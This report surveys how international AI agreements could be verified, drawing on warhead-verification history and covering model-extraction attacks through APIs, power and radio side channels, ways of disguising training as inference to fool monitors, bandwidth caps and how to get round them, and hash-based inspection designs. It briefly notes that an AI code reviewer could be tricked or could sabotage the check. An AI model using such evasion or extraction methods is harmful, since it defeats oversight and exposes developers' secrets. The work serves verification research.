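The method works only if the reference is genuine. Princeton University (2016) listed how to obtain and confirm the reference among the open questions, along with how to use neutron beams safely on actual warheads. The method also has not yet been shown to work on plutonium or weapons uranium, which Philippe and colleagues left to further research.

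Physicists at MIT developed a related method that identifies isotopes by the neutron energies they absorb most strongly. The host places a filter of undisclosed composition in the beam and uses the same filter for the reference and the inspected item. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) estimates that the measurements would take less than an hour. This method protects the design less than the Princeton method does, because inspectors could work out the combined mass and isotopes of the item and the filter, which would give them at least an upper limit on the warhead's contents.

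### Equipment that neither side trusts

All these methods need equipment that both sides trust. The host must be sure that the device does not leak secrets (certification), and the inspector must be sure that the result is a real measurement (authentication). Each check gives the other side a new reason for suspicion, because whoever handles the device could tamper with it. The inspector could hide a recorder in it, and the host could rig it to always report a pass.

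If the IAEA had supplied the equipment for the Trilateral Initiative, Mayhew explains, the United States and Russia would have examined it by methods they would not disclose. They might then have rejected it without giving a reason, or never returned it. If they had accepted it, the IAEA would have had to check it again for tampering. The parties agreed that they would have to design, build and test the equipment together, but the project ended before they could.

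At Sarov, the Americans had helped write the specifications and knew the design. *AVNG Authentication Features*, by Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, describes two modes of operation. In the open mode, used only for unclassified samples, observers could see the full measurements and compare them with the lights. In the secure mode, they saw only the lights. The measuring computer received no information about which mode was in use, so it could not be programmed to give accurate results only when observers could check them.

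The Americans still had to take the Russians' word that the machine matched the design, because they spent the demonstration in a conference room outside the secure area. Each afternoon they watched recordings of that morning's work. To check that the recordings were genuine, the Americans gave the Russians unpredictable objects to film, such as an airline baggage tag, and asked them by telephone to wave at the camera. The Americans also chose one of the samples. Thron and colleagues accept that such measures add confidence but will generally not produce certainty.

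Random selection can replace some of this trust. In one scheme, the inspectors supply several copies of a device and the host takes all but two apart to look for hidden parts. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance of undetected tampering as 2/[n(n − 1)] for n copies, or about 2% for ten. This is the chance that, if two copies are altered, they are the two left intact. If altering one copy is enough to steal the secret, the chance rises to 2/n, or 20% for ten copies. The host would then need a hundred copies to bring it back down to 2%.

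Taking a device apart also exposes a hidden part only if the examiner can recognize it. A modern chip may have millions of components, too small for X-ray images to show. One answer is to use computers from the 1980s, whose larger components are easier to examine, though someone still has to check their software. The bubble detectors use no electronics. Inspectors can take some of them home to test and have others reset and tested after the inspection.

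Kowitt and colleagues at MIT and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built an information barrier without software, using about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and single transistors, each large enough to examine. Only 15 of them carry the raw signal. The circuit counts neutrons that arrive within two agreed time windows, one of which corresponds to an energy that uranium-235 absorbs strongly. The ratio between the counts was 0.372 ± 0.008 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 ± 0.016 for the depleted uranium that served as a fake. The difference is six times the combined uncertainty.

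This is probably the most practical remedy, but it covers only part of the equipment. Kowitt and colleagues did not deal with tampering in the detector, cables, power supply or neutron generator. They have yet to test the circuit with plutonium or against a fake that has the right material in the wrong shape. Changing what the device measures requires physically adjusting the circuit. This is awkward for warheads and would be much more awkward for a monitor on AI chips, because the programs it checks change constantly.

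### Why no treaty uses these devices

Mayhew and colleagues report that no treaty has used any of the systems for confirming warheads, and Kowitt and colleagues say no state has even tried to prove to a treaty partner that it dismantled a warhead. The simplest reason is that no treaty has required inspectors to establish what is inside a warhead. Even the sensor at Votkinsk only had to distinguish between two types of missile.

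Technical doubts have also mattered, because zero-knowledge methods are complex and unfamiliar to negotiators, who would have to defend them to generals and parliaments. But Mayhew thinks the Trilateral Initiative ended mainly because of a loss of political will, and that the parties could probably have resolved their disputes over equipment and cost with more time. One unofficial estimate put the cost at only $10 million a year. Mayhew also argues that governments do not fund verification research unless a treaty is in view, so they have no method ready when they want a treaty.

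The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies has proposed a less intrusive first step, a "warhead passport". States would declare their warheads, and each one would be tracked from site to site with tags, seals and sensors. Nobody would measure what was inside, so the host would risk much less, but the inspector would have to accept at first that the declared objects were warheads. A United Nations group of experts on verifying disarmament is due to begin work in 2027.

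## Measurements of what access to an AI system gives away

Unlike a warhead, which its owner can keep away from strangers between inspections, a commercial AI model constantly answers strangers' questions. Security researchers have measured what those answers reveal and what leaks from the chips that produce them. Their results help show which secrets an inspection would put at risk, because an inspector does little harm by learning what a rival can already buy for a few dollars.

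### What a customer can work out

Customers' programs reach a model through a public interface, or API. A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. APIs have returned some of these probabilities to customers.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) used these probabilities to work out a model's width, the number of values with which it represents each token internally. The model calculates all its scores from those values. If the width were 2, every list of scores would be a mixture of the same two lists. An attacker therefore collects lists until each new one is a mixture of those already collected, and the number collected before that point is the width.

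Carlini and colleagues recovered the entire final layer of two older OpenAI models, whose widths were 1,024 and 2,048, for less than $20. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $200. They reported the weakness to OpenAI and Google, which changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

Most providers now report a probability only for the token the model outputs. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) got around this limit by sending strings of unlikely characters, such as emoji and Braille. These make a model's output so unpredictable that repeated queries return a wide range of tokens. With enough repeats, they collected probabilities for the same set of tokens under many prompts and could estimate the width much as before. They also timed the replies to long prompts. The delay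 grows with the number of layers, so it helps to estimate both the number of layers and the total number of parameters.

Ellis and colleagues tested this on 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters, whose true figures are public. Their width estimates were off by 23% on average. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, their estimates of the number of layers and parameters were off by about half, even when they started from the correct width. The attack typically took about 4 × 10^11 tokens, which would cost $400,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million. It needed 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 method, so the new restrictions made extracting this information much more expensive but did not prevent it.

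Other methods need only the text of the answers and cost far less. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's size by asking it to continue sentences from famous works such as *Alice in Wonderland*, because larger models memorize more of them. This took about 123,000 prompts per model. On 19 open models of known size, every estimate was within a factor of two. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network on each token, the method gives only a minimum size, which in tests was between 11% and 86% of the true size.

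*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from its answers to 1,400 factual questions, which range from common knowledge to the specialties of obscure researchers. A model has to store such facts in its parameters, so its score indicates how many it has. Li calibrated the method on 93 open models and puts the uncertainty of the size estimates at a factor of about 3.2 in either direction. Both researchers applied their methods to commercial models whose developers keep the size secret.

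| Model | Nikolić's minimum | Li's estimate | Li's 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion | 1.6 trillion | 503 billion to 5.1 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405 billion | 766 billion | 240 billion to 2.5 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion | 1.1 trillion | 334 billion to 3.4 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | 111 billion | 2.2 trillion | 677 billion to 6.9 trillion |

Li's estimates all lie above Nikolić's minimums, as they should, but this is a weak check. Small changes in score also shift the estimates a lot. In Li's calibration, a tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 percentage points to the score, so a model that loses five points by declining questions it could answer would be estimated at about half its real size. This probably explains why Li's figure for Claude Opus 4.8, which refuses more often, is only 236 billion parameters.

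The approximate size of a model on public sale is hardly a secret, but its exact size still is. If an inspector knew the exact training compute of the model in the earlier example, which had 40 training tokens per parameter, and estimated its size with Li's method, the estimated number of tokens would be uncertain by a factor of 3.2. The ratio of tokens to parameters would be uncertain by a factor of 3.2², or about 10, so the true ratio of 40 could appear to be anything from 4 to 400, and a competitor would learn very little from it. A military model with no public interface is more exposed, because the first inspector allowed to question it could learn its rough size from 1,400 answers.

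### What the hardware gives off

A monitor on a chip's power supply is meant to show whether the chip is training a model. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and took 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. A classifier used these readings to distinguish between training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

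Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed the training by 28% to 69%. They tested the detector on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught three of the four disguises at least 99% of the time. The disguise that was hardest to detect hid brief updates to a small part of the model among ordinary answers. The detector caught it 48% to 88% of the time, or at least 98% with an extra rule. These experiments all used a single chip, so the figures may not hold for other hardware.

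A meter for a whole data center can be much slower. In large training runs, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so the building's power use pulses about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated this pulse in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) and found that two readings a second were enough to catch at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a data center that was not training AI would still set off about three false alarms a day. By combining a full day of readings, they caught at least 87% of the best-disguised runs and cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% per run. In small training tests, that disguise required 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. Nobody has yet confirmed these detection rates with measurements from a real data center, and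 other work with a similar rhythm also sets off the alarm.

These results suggest a minimum for a resolution limit like the one the Open Skies negotiators agreed on. A meter that reports one average a day would protect the owner well, but inspectors could not use it to recognize training by its pulse, which takes about 172,800 readings a day. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector worked almost as well with only one reading in 256, so a probe on a chip could have a far lower resolution than theirs.

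Even two readings a second show whether the chips are training and, from the pulse, how long each training step takes. If the 87-day run in the earlier example took one step a second, it had about 7.5 million steps, so its 2 × 10^13 tokens come to about 2.7 million per step. Engineers choose this setting with care. An inspector would learn it from the raw readings, but not from a device that released only the words "training" or "not training".

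More detailed signals can reveal which model is running. *Energon* (2025) recorded the power use of data center chips in two-minute samples as the chips ran various language models, and found that each model had its own pattern. Gargiulo and Kulp also cite two studies that reconstructed users' text from signs of which parts of a mixture-of-experts model handled each token. Careless monitoring could therefore expose customers' text as well as information about the developer's model.

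A visitor might not need to touch the equipment to learn a model's structure. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues picked up radio emissions from five high-end consumer graphics chips with an antenna small enough to hide in a backpack. They could work out the structure of a running model from up to 6 meters away and through walls. They identified its layers with 97.6% accuracy and the layers' settings with 94.0% accuracy, but did not try to recover the weights. Their example attacker poses as maintenance staff and walks down the corridor outside an AI company's office.

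Harack and colleagues' view that a walk through a data center shows only layout, hardware and cabling therefore assumes that visitors have been searched for recording equipment. However, Xiao and colleagues recorded one chip at a time, and picking out a single model in a hall where thousands of chips emit similar signals would presumably be much harder.

### Training on another model's answers

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of prompts and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The developer obtains some of the stronger model's ability without seeing its weights, and needs only the access that every customer buys.

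In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. Reuters notes in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models.

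How much Chinese developers gained from distillation is disputed, and the published views are judgments rather than measurements. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the developers called it one factor among several. Li's questions might help settle particular cases, because related models tend to give the same wrong answers about obscure facts and independently trained models rarely do.

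An inspector who asks a publicly sold model a few thousand test questions adds almost nothing to this risk, since any customer could collect far more answers. The risk is greater if the developer has not released the model, or has switched off its refusals so that the inspector can test for dangerous abilities, because the inspector's government would then hold answers that no customer can buy.

### Logs, code and weights

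Security researchers have published far less about training logs and source code, perhaps because anyone who can read them no longer needs an attack. Some of the best evidence comes from what developers have chosen to publish. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used by developers, drawn from published accounts of Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and three of their predecessors. An inspector who read similar documents at a more secretive company could compile a similar list.

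Such a list can be very valuable. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours to train, while Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million on better chips and performed no better. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the difference is about $56 million for one model. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, and better methods may not explain the whole gap, but even a quarter of that saving would justify a serious espionage effort.

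*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) assumes that the inspector might try to steal source code. It proposes having an AI auditor inside protected hardware read the code and answer only a limited number of true-or-false questions. In theory, this caps the leak at about 80 bits (10 bytes) per session. An inspector would need 400 sessions to extract a 4-kilobyte training recipe. But even one answer could be valuable to a competitor deciding whether to invest in a method, if it reveals that a leading company already uses it.

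Weights are the opposite case, since they are extremely valuable but also extremely large. A model with 10^12 parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 1 terabyte. Suppose that the owner lets at most 1 gigabyte a day leave the data center. A thief would then need

10^12 bytes ÷ 10^9 bytes per day = 1,000 days

to remove the weights. The table compares this with other secrets. The sizes of the code and the recipe are assumptions.

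| Secret | Size | Time to get it out |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at one byte per parameter | 1 TB | 1,000 days |
| Weights compressed to half a byte per parameter | 500 GB | 500 days |
| Source code | 100 MB | 2.4 hours |
| Training recipe | 4 KB | 0.35 seconds |

The model would probably be obsolete after 1,000 days, so a cap on outgoing data protects its weights well. The cap does little to protect the recipe, and it would not prevent distillation, because a gigabyte holds roughly 250 million tokens of plain text at four bytes each. A cap this low would also be impractical for a data center that serves many customers, which has to send out far more data every day.

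### Ideas that fit in a person's memory

An inspector can carry a few kilobytes of information out of the building without any device. The damage depends on what the inspector's side needs in order to use the ideas it contains. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites Barnett's finding that researchers developed about half of the 36 innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips, or with less than about 10^21 FLOP in total. At 40% utilization, eight H100s perform that many operations in under four days.

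The transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, is among the examples that needed the least computation. Barnett estimates that the experiments in the original paper used 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 would now finish in about 28 hours. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation because they were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics, although some of them required many chips to test.

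Barnett measured what it took to discover these methods, and copying them should take less. The figures also leave out failed experiments that never reached a published paper, which a competitor who learns the answer can skip. Even a casual remark that an approach failed could save a competitor months.

There is good evidence that small experiments are often not enough. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two leading Google engineers, who say that many ideas that do well in small tests fail at larger scale. It also cites Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the benefits of several of the most important innovations depend on the size of the training run. If the rising trend in Barnett's own data continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, and the median among those that need substantial computation will be about 10^24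 FLOP.

This is reassuring if the inspector comes from a country with few chips, which could neither confirm such an idea nor get much use from it. Between the United States and China, it may make the leak worse, because the more computing it takes to find out what works at scale, the more a rival saves by being told. Suppose that ten ideas look equally promising in small tests, that only one works at scale, and that each large test takes 10^24 FLOP. Testing all ten takes 10^25 FLOP. A rival who hears which one worked can run a single test and save 90% of the computing.

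Know-how loses value with time. Barnett cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to about a third each year. At that rate, a stolen method that cut a rival's computing needs to a third would put the rival about a year ahead. Making inspectors wait a year before joining a competitor would then remove much of the benefit, but it would not stop an inspector from reporting to a rival government immediately.

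### Experiments with inspectors

Nearly all these studies tested customers or outside attackers, and few if any tested people in the position of a treaty inspector. An inspector would have a legal right to see records, visit the building and question staff, could return for years, and might work for a government that can combine the findings with other intelligence. But the owner could also supervise an inspector far more closely than a customer, by searching bags, limiting questions and keeping a copy of everything the inspector recorded. The published error rates and costs therefore don't directly apply to inspections, and it is unclear whether they are too high or too low.

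Daley mentions recent work that measured and reduced leakage, but only in six narrowly defined verification tasks. Researchers have not yet published a good measurement of what a trained engineer remembers after a week at an AI company.

A company could run that experiment without a treaty. It would let a few experienced outside engineers visit under agreed inspection rules, then give them a fixed number of chips and ask them to reproduce one of its unpublished training methods. A second team with the same skills and chips would attempt the task without visiting. The difference in the computing the two teams needed would measure the leak in FLOP, the same unit as the cap that inspectors would be checking.

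## Expert rankings of AI verification measures by what they expose

Until someone runs such an experiment, comparisons between verification measures must rest on expert judgment. Six assessments published between 2024 and 2026 compare ways to verify an AI agreement. Most of them discuss secrecy, but none ranks the measures by how much each exposes.

### How the assessments reached their judgments

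The oldest ranking, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), sorts ten methods by whose consent they need. A state can use five of them on its own, including satellite images and customs data. Three require the inspected state to admit inspectors, and two require chip makers to build monitoring into their products. The list comes from published work, other treaties and informal interviews with experts, and Wasil and colleagues say their process was not systematic. Consent is a reasonable first guide to exposure, because states are most likely to withhold it where they have something to protect. But this ranking puts whistleblowers in the same group as satellite images, although an employee can reveal far more than an image can.

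Baker and colleagues used a more methodical process. They judged each mechanism on effectiveness, false alarms, confidentiality, security, setup speed and cost, then looked for ways to improve it and judged it again. They also interviewed 18 experts, mainly to find errors and gaps. Their interview guide includes a question about which mechanisms look promising, but none about how the mechanisms compare in what they expose. They put a mechanism on the main list if it could plausibly meet every criterion, so they used confidentiality to screen mechanisms rather than rank them.

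Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate each mechanism's feasibility and estimate how many years it would take to develop. Harack and colleagues instead rate types of agreement by whether states could verify them today and after five years of serious effort.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* comes closest to ranking verification measures by what they expose. Scher divides 28 mechanisms into four groups and ranks the mechanisms within each group by priority. The order is an informal judgment that weighs privacy, development work and difficulty against effectiveness, so an intrusive measure can still rank near the top. Among the 12 mechanisms for organizations that have declared themselves, full-time resident auditors rank second. Keeping records for inspectors to request ranks tenth, although Scher expects it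 to be more palatable.

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, is the only assessment based on treaty data. It covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. International inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly. The paper therefore proposes continuous remote monitoring as the first layer of an AI agreement, with site visits as a backstop. Because the data come from treaty texts, they don't show how much sensitive information the monitoring exposed.

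Some of the six assessments also share contributors. Scher wrote one and co-wrote two others, including Harack's, and Miles Brundage worked on both Baker's and Harack's. Agreement among the six is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among six separate groups would be.

### From least to most exposing

The table below combines these assessments with the evidence on leaks. It ranks measures by how valuable the exposed secrets are and how hard the loss would be to undo, and it assumes that every device and seal works as designed. The order is a judgment and does not appear in any published source.

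| Measure | What it can prove | What it exposes | To whom | What would reduce the exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and energy data | A large site exists | Location, rough scale | Any state with the sensors | Very little, since nobody needs the owner's consent |
| Chip records | Who owns which chips | Total capacity, spending, suppliers | Registry staff, perhaps member states | Ranges instead of exact numbers |
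| Site visits to count chips | The declared chips are there | Layout, cabling, chance sights | Visiting inspectors | Escorts, random samples, separate siting |
| Network or power monitors | How heavily the chips work, and perhaps whether they are training | Timing of runs, and any readable traffic | Whoever reads the device or tampered with it | Coarse readings, no outside connection |
| On-chip reporting | Where a chip is, or what it ran | Anything from rough location to the full workload | Inspectors, chip makers, successful hackers | Reports limited to a certificate |
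| Sealed re-running of sampled work | A declared run happened as described | Only the result, unless the seal fails | Inspectors, or whoever breaks the seal | Joint guarding, very small outputs |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | A hidden project or false record exists | Potentially anything the staff know | Interviewers and their employers | Agreed questions, narrow channels |
| Review of logs and code | Which procedure the owner used | Training methods, efficiency | Reviewers | Software that reports only violations |
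| Resident auditors | Day-to-day compliance | Plans, failures, conversations | Auditors, and later their new employers | Limited contact with home, waiting periods |
| Direct access to weights | What the model can do | The product itself | Anyone who copies them | Tests on machines the owner controls |

Several of these rankings are debatable. Sealed re-running, which repeats part of a declared computation inside a protected data center, exposes little only while the protection holds. Scher and Thiergart think code and weights could become as sensitive to a government as the location of its nuclear weapons. If that protection failed, sealed re-running would fall from the middle of the table to the bottom.

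*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes whistleblowers as minimally invasive, which would put them near the top of the ranking. That seems right if they report through a narrow channel, but they could rank lower if inspectors hold open-ended interviews. Baker and colleagues describe a possible narrow channel. The company regularly sends staff to an office guarded by the inspector, and every visit lasts the same amount of time so that nobody can identify the whistleblower. An employee reads the company's declaration on a computer while representatives of both sides sit where they cannot see the screen. The employee then tells the inspector whether the declaration is true. The inspector takes away only that answer and a cryptographic commitment, which shows whether the declaration matches the one the company submitted elsewhere. The company can later ask its staff whether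 the inspector pressed them for anything more.

An agreement's rule determines how far down the table its verification must go. Baker and colleagues point out that checking a cap on how much computing power a party may own requires no information about how that power is used. Inspectors would need declarations of ownership and a way to find undeclared clusters, which the first three measures might largely provide. Checking a rule about how developers train their models requires sealed re-running or a more exposing measure.

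### Using inspectors while the technology is immature

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technology that is not ready. In their clearest example, they estimate that remote location checks able to withstand a hostile government are at least two years away, but inspectors could count chips and install cameras now. Secure processors that monitor what a chip does might take two to five years, but an inspector could read the code instead.

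These two substitutions preserve the inspector's confidence equally well, but they expose different amounts of the owner's secrets. Counting chips by hand exposes a little more than a remote check would, mainly the inside of the building. Reading code exposes the training method, which the secure processor is meant to keep hidden. Baker and colleagues reserve direct code inspection for the last stages of an investigation, after requests for clarification and more intensive checks have failed, and accept that it would break confidentiality.

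Experts disagree about what states can verify today partly because they make different assumptions about access. Scher and Thiergart think states could probably verify many agreements very soon if they had the political will, but they assume governments alarmed enough to grant a lot of access. Harack and colleagues say that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centers compute. They assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that any check must protect it. Access can replace technology much sooner in a commercial data center than in a military one.

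Scher and Thiergart suggest one compromise between reading all the code and waiting for better devices. An inspector reads the code once while recording the chips' power use during permitted work. Afterward, the inspector monitors only power use and looks at the code again if it stops matching the recording. Any major software change would also require another look at the code, so a developer that overhauled its software every month would expose its code 12 times a year.

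Another option is to restrict the hardware so that inspectors have less to find out. Scher and Thiergart favor dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips can then answer users' questions but cannot efficiently join a large training run. Suppose that a group produces 100,000 tokens of text a second, at four bytes each. It needs to send out 0.4 megabytes a second, so a limit of 1 megabyte a second would be enough. To train the model with 5 × 10^11 parameters from the earlier example, each group would have to share an adjustment for every parameter after each step. At two bytes per adjustment, one exchange would take

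(5 × 10^11 × 2 bytes) ÷ (10^6 bytes per second) = 10^6 seconds,

or more than 11 days, for a step that might otherwise take a second.

Inspectors could confirm the limit by examining the cables and network equipment, without seeing any code. This would protect the owner's secrets, but a limit this strict might rule out serving images or video. Developers could also get around the limit by compressing the adjustments or exchanging them less often, and Scher and Thiergart warn that progress in distributed training may defeat the method. In an emergency, an owner could cut the power to its chips, which would prove that they were not training and reveal almost nothing else, but this would be enormously expensive.

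### Whether people leak more than devices

Baker and colleagues consider human auditors harder to reconcile with confidentiality than fixed software tests. Human auditors are useful because they can design each test based on the result of the last one, but to do this they have to see intermediate results. The parties can decide how much the auditors see, from a single yes or no to unlimited access.

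An AI auditor could adapt its tests, and the parties could erase its memory afterward. In 2025 Baker and colleagues were unsure when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough for this work. A year later, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* put AI-assisted code review first among the measures for declared organizations. Scher's remaining worries include the possibility that the company could trick the AI reviewer or that the reviewer could sabotage the check.

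Monitoring devices can also leak secrets. Baker and colleagues warn that someone could build hidden spying or sabotage functions into a network tap or power sensor. A tap is useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the owner hands over the key, and sharing the key could weaken the owner's security. Precise monitoring might need millions of sensors, one on every chip. If they share a design, one flaw could expose every site at once, whereas a disloyal inspector can betray only the sites they have visited.

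Harack and colleagues would avoid adding new monitoring functions to AI chips, because nobody can check the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. They prefer simple, separate devices, which both sides could make together in older factories.

Whether inspectors or monitoring devices pose the greater risk depends on the secret. Inspectors can carry away methods and plans but not a terabyte of weights, while a compromised device can copy customers' text or military data for months. Inspectors are therefore the greater risk to a company whose lead depends on a few ideas, but a defense ministry may have more to fear from the devices they install.

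Inspectors' later careers add to the risk that people will leak secrets. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers at frontier AI companies at $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits its staff to seven years. An AI inspectorate with similar pay and the same limit would be training people for the companies it inspects. A one-year waiting period before inspectors could join those companies would help, but paying them even $500,000 for that year would cost about four to six times their annual salary.

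Who employs the inspector also matters. Baker and colleagues think that owners would trust a third party more readily than a rival state, but that it would take longer to set up and would lack the major powers' intelligence. They suggest a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. In the treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, agreements between two states used the states' own inspectors 95% of the time. If the United States and China followed that pattern, every secret in the table would go directly to the rival state, which could make the most use of it.

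### Several weak measures or one strong one

Wasil and colleagues recommend combining imperfect methods so that each covers gaps in the others. Baker and colleagues propose six layers, each able to verify compliance by itself once fully developed. Harack and colleagues suggest running two separate technical schemes in parallel.

Adding layers of verification helps the inspector catch violations but increases the owner's risk of losing a secret, because a single layer is enough to do either. Suppose that each layer misses 10% of violations and has a 5% chance of leaking, and that the layers fail independently. With these invented figures, adding a second layer cuts the chance of missing a violation from 10% to 1% but raises the chance of a leak from 5% to nearly 10%.

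Two weak measures can also reveal something together that neither reveals alone. In the earlier example, chip records and a power meter would be enough to estimate the cost of the training run.

Weak measures do not always add up to a strong one. Baker and colleagues divide verification into separate tasks, including finding hidden clusters and checking that declared work was permitted, and note that a cheater will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst. Satellite images, energy data and customs records all help find hidden clusters, but a state could add more measures of that kind and still not know what a declared cluster had trained.

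The best argument for weak measures is that inspectors can start with coarse monitoring and ask for more only when something looks wrong, so a party that complies should rarely have to reveal its code. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would have unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state had to make an accusation. This would avoid the political reluctance that has left the OPCW's challenge inspections unused, but false alarms would also trigger inspections. If each of 50 data centers set off a false alarm on one day in 1,000, inspectors would make about 18 unnecessary visits a year. An automatic request for clarification would expose less than an automatic visit, and Baker and colleagues put such requests first.

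### Keeping AI data centers away from military sites

The same inspection exposes more in some buildings than in others. Harack and colleagues advise keeping military equipment away from AI data centers, which would let inspectors enter later without causing serious security concerns. A government can do this before any treaty exists and without its rivals' cooperation. Doing so before construction is also much cheaper than doing it afterward. Brazil and its inspectors, for example, are planning together for a reactor before it is built.

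Housing AI chips apart from sensitive work helps most with measures that bring people or sensors into a building. An inspector counting chips in a purely commercial data center cannot come across a weapons laboratory, and a network tap there is less likely to pick up military traffic. Scher and Thiergart add that if AI chips share a building with other important computers, cutting power to the chips in an emergency would shut down those computers too. They also propose concentrating AI chips in fewer data centers, which would leave fewer places to inspect but make each a more valuable target for spies and missiles.

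Distance does not protect secrets in the computation itself. If a defense ministry rents chips in a commercial data center, a review of the logs exposes its work wherever the data center is. The ministry could move that work to its own site, but if the agreement covered military AI, inspectors would then need access to that site. If the agreement exempted military AI, the site would be an obvious place to cheat. Harack and colleagues suggest research on data centers in shipping containers. Inspectors could verify these, and a military could then move them to an undisclosed location under continued monitoring. This would hide the location from the other side, provided that the monitoring equipment did not reveal it.

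## Prototypes that filter what an AI inspector learns

Engineers have designed several filters to stop the inspector from seeing the evidence that sealed re-running and network taps produce, and have built parts of some. One of the most detailed designs appears in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a June 2026 working paper by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Cankaya assumes the hardest case, in which rival states with first-rate hackers check each other and each state colludes with its own companies.

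### From a customer's question to a verdict

Suppose a customer sends a question to a model in a monitored data center. The question and answer travel over the cable that links a group of chips to the outside world, mixed with file transfers and other customers' traffic. The inspector's network tap divides this traffic into groups of packets without interpreting it. For each group, it computes a hash, a short code that changes completely if a single character of the traffic changes. These hashes are the cryptographic commitments, and the inspector receives nothing else at this stage.

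The owner needs proof that the tap sends only hashes. A glass splitter on the outgoing fiber gives the owner a copy of the signal, which the owner checks against hashes recomputed from its own record of the traffic. A malicious tap could still hide a message in the timing or shape of its light pulses, so the owner's equipment converts the light to an electrical signal and back, then sends it on at batched or random times. The inspector gets a copy of the converted signal to confirm that the owner hasn't altered the hashes.

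The owner stores the traffic and writes a manifest, which lists what each stretch of hashes contains. Later the inspector picks some hashes at random and sends the selection over a one-way link into an isolated room in the data center. The owner must then supply the matching traffic and the settings of the original computation. The room holds at least three small computer clusters with different hardware and software. The owner, the inspector and a third party each have one they trust.

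Each cluster rebuilds the question and answer, checks them against the hashes, and runs the model again to see whether it gives the recorded answer. Software then applies the agreed rules, for instance by checking that the model is on an approved list. A result leaves the room only if the clusters agree, and both sides receive it. If every check passes, the result can be just the hashes the inspector asked about. If the traffic is missing or doesn't match its hash, the owner has failed the check. A different answer on the re-run or a disagreement between the clusters leads to an investigation.

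Neither side has to trust the other's chips. The need for such trust delayed the warhead detectors. The two sides do still have to trust the guards and sensors around the building, and the splitters and one-way links, which contain no logic and are simple enough to examine.

### What still gets through

The inspector could make its cluster disagree on purpose, so that no result came out. The inspector would learn one bit of information from the missing result, such as whether the model uses a certain method. Cankaya proposes a limit on such faults, beyond which the owner may suspect spying. Ten faults would reveal only 10 bits, far less than a training recipe contains, but Cankaya warns that even a few bits could matter when the room holds weights and customers' data.

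Short messages are another weak point. Chatbots often send their answers one token at a time, and if each hash covered one token, the inspector could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in a typical vocabulary and look up every word. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* assumes an attacker with a chip as fast as those that mine bitcoin, which could try 5.2 × 10^20 possibilities in a month. If about 1,000 tokens are plausible at each point in a sentence, the attacker could guess any sequence of up to

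log(5.2 × 10^20) ÷ log(1,000) ≈ 6.9 tokens.

Sending ten tokens at a time would prevent this, as would hashing 100 packets together.

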